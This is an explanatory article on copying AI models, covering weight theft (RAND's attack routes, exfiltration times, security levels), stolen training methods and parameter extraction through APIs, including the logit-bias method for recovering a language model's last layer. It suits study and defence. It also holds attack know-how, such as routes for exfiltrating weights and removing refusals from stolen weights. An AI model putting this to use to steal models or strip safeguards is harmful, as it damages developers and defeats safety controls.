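# Copying an AI model through its API and stealing it by hacking

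## AI models, their weights and access through an API

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best AI models but keep the models on servers they control. Someone who wants one of these models without the expense of building it can try to copy it through its API or steal it by hacking.

An intruder with an engineer's password, or an engineer who already has access, can copy the file that holds the model to a machine outside the company. That person then has the same model as the company and can run it without contacting the company again.

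A firm could open accounts with the company, pay the listed price, send in a few million questions over some months and train its own model on the answers. Without breaking into any system or gaining access to the file of weights, it would end up with a different model that answers many questions much as the original would.

People use "stealing a model" to mean both copying it through its API and taking its weights file by hacking. To understand how much the two differ, one needs to know what the file contains and what a paying customer can see through the API.

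### Tokens, weights and training

A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, estimates that three words make about four tokens on average.

The model is a very long chain of arithmetic. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers, layer after layer, using other numbers, called weights, that stay the same from one request to the next. The architecture is the plan of how the layers fit together. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

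At the end of the chain comes one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The score is a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens could continue a sentence, with logits of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the whole process for the next one. Services that disclose the probabilities give them as logarithms, or logprobs. A logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so logprobs give users nearly the same information as the logits.

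Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro largely by applying a large round of reinforcement learning, across several hundred fields, to its earlier K3. A developer can copy another company's model through its API by using it to supply the good answers or grade the attempts in this later training.

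Pretraining is the expensive part of making a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The weights contain the result of that spending and of the developer's knowledge about data and methods, but they are only a file. At two bytes per weight, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. A version compressed to half a byte per weight needs about 1.4 terabytes.

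To use such a file, a thief still needs only computing power and the model's architecture, according to RAND. In 2024, the computing power to run the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. Hardware is an obstacle for a hobbyist, since even the compressed K3.1 Pro is far too big for a single consumer graphics card, as 问舟 points out. It is hardly an obstacle for a company or government that can buy or rent data-centre machines. Once the model runs on the thief's own machines, the developer can no longer monitor its use or refuse a request.

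### What a customer sees

A customer uses a closed model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the provider over the internet, and the provider runs the model and sends back an answer, but not the weights.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) divides this exchange into what the customer can send, what the provider does to the model's output before releasing it, and what the customer receives. A customer can send a prompt, and often standing instructions, the earlier turns of a conversation and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Some providers also let the customer write the first words of the reply, which the model then continues. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, allows this; Anthropic stopped allowing it with its Claude 4.6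 models. Before returning the reply, the provider may filter out unsafe or copyrighted passages, cut the reply short if it is too long, or replace part of it with a summary.

An API always gives the customer text, but providers have increasingly restricted access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed customers how to get the log probability (logprob) of every token in an answer, along with those of a few likely alternatives. A table in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how access has since shrunk. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic has never offered it. The newest top models restrict access further. OpenAI's *Using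 GPT-6* tells customers to remove the logprobs setting whenever reasoning is switched on, and GPT-6 Astra has no way to switch reasoning off.

Across the rest of the market, too, only some models return logprobs. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a one-letter prompt to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Of the 710 endpoints that replied properly, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Libon and colleagues attribute the restrictions to the risk that customers would use logprobs to extract parts of the model.

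Providers also withhold the model's reasoning. Most leading models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is valuable to a copyist because it contains the method as well as the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for the trace, but none of them shows it to customers. A sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer pays for all of them but sees only 162. OpenAI will add a summary of the reasoning on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and its recent models send none by default. The customer instead gets an encrypted copy of the reasoning, to send back as is if the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the service may also refuse a request that tries to get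 the model to include its reasoning in the answer.

An API customer doesn't see the model's weights, architecture, training data, raw reasoning or nearly all of its logits. But by asking millions of questions, the customer can collect millions of samples of the model's behaviour on subjects they choose.

### Closed and open-weight models

A model that outsiders can use only through the developer's service is called closed. Some developers publish the weights instead. On November 5, 2026, Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for anyone to download and deploy, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Journalists often call such models "open source". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* uses "open-weight", which is more exact because a developer can publish the weights without publishing its training data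 and methods.

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can see the probability of every token and the model's reasoning, both of which an API hides. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recommends its method mainly for open-weight models because the method depends on those probabilities. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the unedited reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this feature for now.

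So the acts in question matter only for closed models. Once a developer has made a model public, RAND observes, nobody gains anything by guarding particular copies of it. Nobody needs to infer a weight that they can look up. Training another model on its answers requires no account, and the developer has no account to close. (A licence may still set conditions on use, but that is a dispute over terms, with no secret left to protect.)

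If a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's closed model and then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download the result. Moonshot is one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic and US agencies accused in 2026 of training on the answers of closed American models.

### Three acts and the words for them

Weight theft means taking a copy of the weights file without permission, by hacking or through an insider. Parameter extraction means working out some of a model's weights or dimensions, such as the width of its layers, from its answers. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

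Distillation is an ordinary technique, older than the language models behind today's chatbots. In its original form, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. If a picture classifier gives "dog" 90%, "wolf" 9% and "teapot" almost nothing, the student learns not only that the picture shows a dog but also that this dog looks rather like a wolf. Libon and colleagues describe the simpler form usually used with language models, in which someone collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the pairs. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this while complaining about rivals, and so does NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a US government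 advisory on the same subject.

The terms for distillation vary when the teacher belongs to someone else. Anthropic uses "distillation attacks", while the three agencies use both "malicious distillation" and "extraction". *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting copied models, calls distillation through an API "model extraction". *RAPID* (2026), on protecting image generators, uses "model stealing" and "model distillation" interchangeably. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) uses "model extraction" for both imitating a model's behaviour and recovering some of its real weights. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses "model extraction" most broadly, to include unauthorised access to the model's files as well, so the term would cover both the intruder and the paying customer of the opening scenes.

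Some work does distinguish copying a model through its API from stealing its weights. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) proposes a defence against distillation and states that it does not protect against direct weight theft or a treacherous insider. But when a source says only that one company "extracted" another's model, readers cannot tell whether the company took a file, a few numbers or a set of transcripts.

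From here on, "extraction" appears without a qualifier only in quotations. *Copying by query* means any attempt to reproduce a model from its answers, including parameter extraction and distillation. *Unauthorised distillation* is distillation that the teacher model's owner has forbidden.

### Four questions

These acts are more reliably classified by what the taker gets, what access they use, whose permission they have and whom they act for than by their names.

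Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model, including abilities they never thought to ask about. Parameter extraction recovers some correct information about the model, but not a working model. Distillation trains a separate student model with its own weights and copies no part of the original. The student should resemble the original most in the subjects the questions covered most.

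Developers build defences around the weights file, and a thief has to defeat them or persuade an insider to help. Copying a model by query uses the API, which the developer opened to customers. Some cases combine the two, as when someone hijacks a customer's account and sends questions through it. That person has committed an intrusion but obtains only the model's answers.

Permission distinguishes a developer that distils its own model from a rival that distils it against the developer's wishes, since both can use the same procedure. Permission can also be partial, as when Anthropic sells Claude to businesses in many countries but offers no commercial access in China. Proxy resellers, who sell access to people the developer does not serve, make it harder to tell what is permitted, because the person asking the questions may have an agreement with the reseller but none with the developer.

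The last question is the hardest to answer from the technical evidence, because a lone criminal, a company or a government could use the same file or the same transcripts. "State-linked" can mean that a government ordered the act, paid for it, or knew about it and let it happen, and a company's nationality does not show which.

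## Stealing model weights by intrusion

In weight theft, an intruder or insider copies the weights file without authorisation. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the theft. Deleting or altering the weights is sabotage rather than theft.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 falls just outside the definition because the people involved gained access to models but not their weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used it to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Anthropic could not have ended their use of the model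 this way if they had copied its weights.

A leak counts as weight theft when someone allowed to use a model's weights passes them to people who aren't. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### What the thief gains and lacks

A thief with an exact copy of the model, out of the developer's sight, can also escape its safeguards.

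Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate from its weights. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, which are programs that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. According to a security blog's commentary on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has the broader classifiers. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users after pre-release tests found a leap in its ability to attack computer systems. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's weights too.

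Other safeguards are in the weights, because training teaches a model to refuse some requests. A thief can remove these refusals by training the model on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing than the original training. The thief can also see the logits and reasoning traces that the API withholds, which makes the stolen model more useful for training other models than API access is.

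Besides the architecture, the thief needs computing power, but running the model on a small scale is cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost at most $5,000. An intelligence agency or a criminal group could easily afford that. A company that wanted to offer the stolen model to millions of people would need data centres and would have to explain where the model came from.

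Stolen weights don't give the thief the ability to train the next model, because the file doesn't include the data, the training software or the record of which experiments failed. RAND points out that reproducing the weights from scratch takes all the computing, data and methods that went into them. A thief can train the stolen model further and perhaps improve it, but doesn't get the improvements the developer makes after the theft.

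### Routes to the file

A developer could protect the weights very well by keeping them on one machine with no connections, but then nobody could use the model. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves.

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal the weights file, in nine groups. RAND generally included an attack only if there was evidence that it had been used against some computer system. It also included a few attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to emerge, or that several experts vouched for based on secret cases.

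Software flaws that let an attacker run unauthorised commands on a machine are among the most familiar routes. Many of these flaws are old. The people who broke into LastPass, a password manager, started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't dealt with, so keeping software up to date doesn't protect against it. States and other large organisations collect zero-days and use them repeatedly, so RAND warns against judging an attack by what its tools would cost to buy. A way into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one spends far less on its next target.

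An attacker can also trick an employee or find an exposed password, log in as someone else, and then gain wider permissions. Or they can avoid the main defences by finding another copy of the weights on a less protected machine. For this reason, RAND recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Many other controls also depend on this.

Attackers can also compromise the outside cloud services, equipment or code that an AI company relies on, so they may not have to attack the company directly. Physical attacks range from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

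Then there are the developer's own people. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. (RAND also counts parameter extraction and distillation among its 38 attacks, although neither requires a break-in.)

Securing one route against theft does little to secure the others. For example, a disgruntled employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent software security.

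### Getting terabytes out of the building

The size of the file helps the defender. People measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, and their size gives an idea of how much data a thief might have to move.

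| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| K3.1 Pro, compressed (1.4 terabytes) | 3.1 hours | 31 hours | 130 days |
| K3.1 Pro, two bytes per weight (5.6 terabytes) | 12.4 hours | 5.2 days | 519 days |

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by capping the outbound traffic of the machines that hold them. A transfer that would have finished overnight then takes months, which gives defenders more time to notice it. A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file first, but this somewhat lowers the model's quality.

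Anthropic included such caps, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", in the protections it introduced under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could do serious harm. The standard also includes two-party authorisation, so one person can't approve a sensitive action alone.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate work. Others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use. The disagreement may depend partly on where the cap is placed. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, is sending 32 megabits per second. That rate is enough to transfer a terabyte in less than three days, so a cap low enough to delay a thief would also cut off customers. A cap on a single machine, or on storage that customers never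 use, can be much tighter.

A cap on network traffic doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. RAND's recommendations for stronger security therefore include searching the premises for unauthorised devices and, at a higher level, banning devices from the area around the weights.

### RAND's attackers, scores and security levels

RAND's main contribution is a scale that relates a developer's defences to the attackers those defences can keep out. To build it, RAND interviewed 32 people (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry and two were experts on insider threats.

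RAND first sorted attacks into five "operational capacities" by the resources and skill behind them. These range from amateur attacks to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each capacity includes all the abilities of the ones below it.

With the experts' help, RAND then scored how feasible each of the 38 attacks is for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. If an attack targets a particular defence, RAND assumes the company has it. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks too. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and the risk.

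Each score covers a single operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). RAND says the leading cyber powers can carry out operations in its fourth capacity category more than 100 times a year.

RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belong at each security level. It generally put a protection in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to prevent. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for the three weaker capacities but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals may overlook those eight.

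| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
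| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows of a flaw that nobody else does. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. A company at SL2 doesn't have to assume this, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

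At SL4, a developer can no longer trust ordinary software and hardware at the most important points. A limit on outbound data has to be built into the equipment, so that an intruder who controls the software can't remove it. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. Many of the experts independently called this an important next step, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

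SL5, the most cautiously defined level, is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND said in 2024 that no developer could achieve it yet. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Staff would have to accept supervised access and frequent inspections, and security would take priority over keeping the service running.

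### Expert judgement as evidence

The levels are a careful summary of informed opinion, and RAND did not test them by having state hackers attack a company at each level. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. It also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

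The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever much hinder a state operation with top priority. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A claim that a company has reached SL2 therefore has firmer support than a claim that its defences would stop a state.

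RAND reasonably warns that its scores may be too low, because the public learns of only a fraction of the attacks that states carry out, and often years later. The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the scores are too low or too high, so they have to trust experts who can't describe all of their evidence.

The scores are also from 2024, and hacking tools have changed since. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* (December 2026), a Reuters story, describes a tool called Artex that uses AI to automate attacks and lets hackers target many organisations in quick succession. If such tools allow a criminal group to do what once took a state agency, the protections RAND chose for SL3 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

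### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. A second summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below SL3, so it isn't clear whether either has reached it.

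Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, was more definite. She told the newspaper that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below what they would need against a state like China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on security doesn't match their statements about risk, and that they should have to do more.

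Anthropic disputed this account, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because SL3 depends on details that an outsider can't easily check, such as who can read the weights and whether copying them sets off an alarm.

But the weight security appendix of Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report says that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. State attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws and sophisticated insiders are out of scope. Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. According to Faisal, it also says that it is investing heavily to become able to. So Anthropic and its critics agree that it can't reliably keep out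 a capable state, and disagree only about whether it has reached SL3.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may be part of that disagreement. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, such as disgruntled employees. In its published safety policy, Anthropic has promised protection against "basic insider risk" but not against insiders who are sophisticated or under a state's control. A company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, despite the similar names.

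The risk report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights. Besides caps on outbound traffic and two-party approval, they include hardware security keys, a list of approved programs that blocks all others from running, hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts, and monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It has good reasons to keep weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions mean readers can't tell how well most of these controls work.

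Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences, and a better model attracts more capable thieves. The company also expects its measures against misuse and distillation to make weight theft more attractive, because stricter customer checks and answers that are less useful for training make the model harder to copy through the API.

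For OpenAI, the reported rating rests on the two unnamed people and on Rosen's judgement. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Stolen training methods

A thief inside an AI company may find algorithmic insights more useful than the weights. These insights are the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover them.

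Stealing a training method is different from stealing weights, even if the thief breaks into the same building or network to get it. The thief still needs data and computing power to train a model. But while a weights file is only one model, a good training method can improve every model the thief later trains.

Stolen methods could reduce the computing power a thief needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who obtained two years of progress at once could get the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. This is an upper bound on what a thief could gain, since researchers published many of these advances and a developer could use those without stealing anything.

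The same trend makes stolen weights lose value. If a model cost $100 million in computing to train at the time of the theft, an honest competitor using better methods could match it two years later for about $12.5 million, even if computing got no cheaper.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A thousand-word description of a training method takes up about 6,000 bytes. Under the cap that makes a terabyte of weights take 93 days to transfer, the description would take a twentieth of a second. A researcher could also remember the method and explain it in person, without using a network. Insights are in code on developers' laptops, in documents and chat messages, and in the memories of many employees. An engineer who moves to a rival takes some of them along, perhaps without meaning to.

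Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which insights can leak. Those they consulted rated the routes that involve people, along with other weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. Some insights leak without theft, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

The main defence is to divide up the information so that few people or machines have all of it. There are five levels of security, as there are for weights. The two lowest are largely good security habits that leading developers may already have. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insider threats. The two highest might require a company to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, vet staff to government standards and move work into shielded rooms. These restrictions would probably hamper research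 more than strict protection of weights does, because researchers need to talk to each other but can often do their jobs without copying a weights file.

A model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so a company that wants to protect its methods has to protect its weights too. The level of protection can differ between the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

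## Recovering a model's parameters by querying it

A customer can sometimes work out part of a model from its answers alone, without going near the weights file. Parameters are the numbers that define a model, and in a language model nearly all of them are weights. Take a much simpler model, with two inputs and a secret formula:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5

A customer who sends (0, 0) gets back 5, which is the constant. Sending (1, 0) returns 8, so the first weight is 8 − 5 = 3. Sending (0, 1) returns 3, so the second weight is 3 − 5 = −2. After three queries the customer has the whole model and can stop paying for it. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough, regardless of how much data the owner used to train it.

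### Small models on commercial services

In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML trained models on customers' data and hosted them. BigML and Google also let model owners charge others for predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which estimate the probability p that an input belongs to a class:

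p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Since ln(p / (1 − p)) equals w·x + b, anyone who can see p precisely can compute that logarithm and solve the same kind of equations as before. The services returned p to high precision as a confidence score.

The BigML models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point with its own answer and confidence score. A tree has no equation to solve, so the researchers used the answer and score to identify each end point. They changed one feature of the input at a time and checked when the answer or score changed, which showed them where each question divided the inputs.

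| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression on handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression on income data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on credit data | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on a survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

In all four cases the copy matched the original on every input the researchers tested. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying the two regressions cost 7 and 15 cents. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the affected companies in February 2016.

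An obvious defence is to return the answer but hide the confidence score. Copying then took more queries but was still possible. For linear models with two classes, the average number of queries rose from 41 to about 2,050, though 827 were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

They also copied small neural networks on their own machines. The equations for a neural network can't be solved directly, so the copyist adjusts a second network until its answers fit those of the original. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

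### Accuracy, fidelity and exact copies

Whether such a copy is good enough depends on what the copyist wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aims, accuracy, which is how often the copy gets the task right, and fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. If the original mislabels a husky as a wolf, a faithful copy does too, while an accurate copy labels it as a dog.

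Someone who wants a product to sell cares mostly about accuracy, while someone who wants to experiment privately on a copy to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity. The distinction still matters for language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of copying a model from its text and found that the ranking of these methods depends on the measure used.

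The strictest kind of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy and the original give the same output for every possible input. Even functionally equivalent networks can have different weights. In many networks, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving all the weights coming out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. Queries can therefore reveal at most one of many networks that behave identically.

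Jagielski and colleagues gave several reasons why even this is hard for large networks. One is that some of a network's behaviour may appear only in a tiny part of its input space, where queries can easily miss it. They proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k need on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. For ordinary image pixels p is 256, so a network only 30 units wide could require about 256^10 (roughly 10^24) queries. The researchers constructed these networks as a worst case, and real ones may be easier to copy. Still, no method can exactly copy every network with a practical number of queries.

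Training a copy on the original's answers has a different problem, which is that randomness in training makes the copy differ from the original. The researchers tested this with small pictures of clothing, training the copies on the same images as the original. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test pictures. When the researchers also gave the copies the original's starting weights and order of examples, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors don't do the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. On images of random noise, agreement was between 59% and 66%.

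Jagielski and colleagues also recovered weights directly. They used networks whose units output zero until their input passes a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line. As the input moves gradually in one direction, the network's output forms a series of straight segments, and each bend marks the point where one unit switches on or off. The change in slope at the bend reveals that unit's weights. Once the first layer is known, the second can be calculated with ordinary algebra.

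The method took about 150,000 queries for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000. The smaller copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images, and the larger one disagreed on two. However, the method needed the raw logits at 64-bit precision and worked only for networks with two layers. In a deeper network, it's hard to tell which layer a bend comes from, and the copyist can't directly control the inputs to the later layers. Small errors in the first layer also grow in each layer after it.

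### The last layer of a language model

A large language model is an even harder target. It accepts only tokens, so a customer can't change an input very slightly and look for bends in the output. It also has far more layers and weights, and its API returns only a few rounded numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by starting at the output end and recovering only the last layer.

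By the time a prompt reaches the last layer, the model has reduced it to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

z = W h

The table has many more rows than columns. The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden size (the length of its hidden vector) of only 8,192.

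A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows why this matters. The customer sees only the logits in the last three columns, not the weights or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Weights (secret) | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

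The third column is three times the first minus the second. The logits for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two columns, because the model computes them from only two hidden numbers. Four logits could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the customer learns that the hidden size is two.

In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. The standard way to deal with this is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much the data vary along each. For the toy table, the three measurements, called singular values, are about 9.2, 7.4 and 0. For a real model, an attacker collects more sets of logits than the likely hidden size and looks for the point where the singular values suddenly drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden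 size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

The logits also reveal the last layer itself, up to a point. In the toy example, the first two columns of logits equal W multiplied by a two-by-two table of the hidden vectors. The customer doesn't know that small table, so they know W only up to an unknown mixing of its two columns. (With real data, SVD supplies a more precise version of the same thing.)

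Queries can't remove this uncertainty completely, because rotating the weights in W and every hidden vector to match leaves all the logits the same. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how to narrow it down. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere. Fitting that shape leaves only a rotation unknown.

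### Getting logits out of OpenAI's API

No commercial API returned all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let a customer add a number to the logit of any token, for example to stop the model from using a certain word.

By adding a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, the researchers could push them into the top five, next to the token R that was originally the likeliest. They then compared each one with R:

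z_i − z_R = logprob_i − logprob_R − B

Each query gives four logits relative to R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Slower methods work without any logprobs, by adjusting the bias until the model outputs a different token.

They tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
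| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
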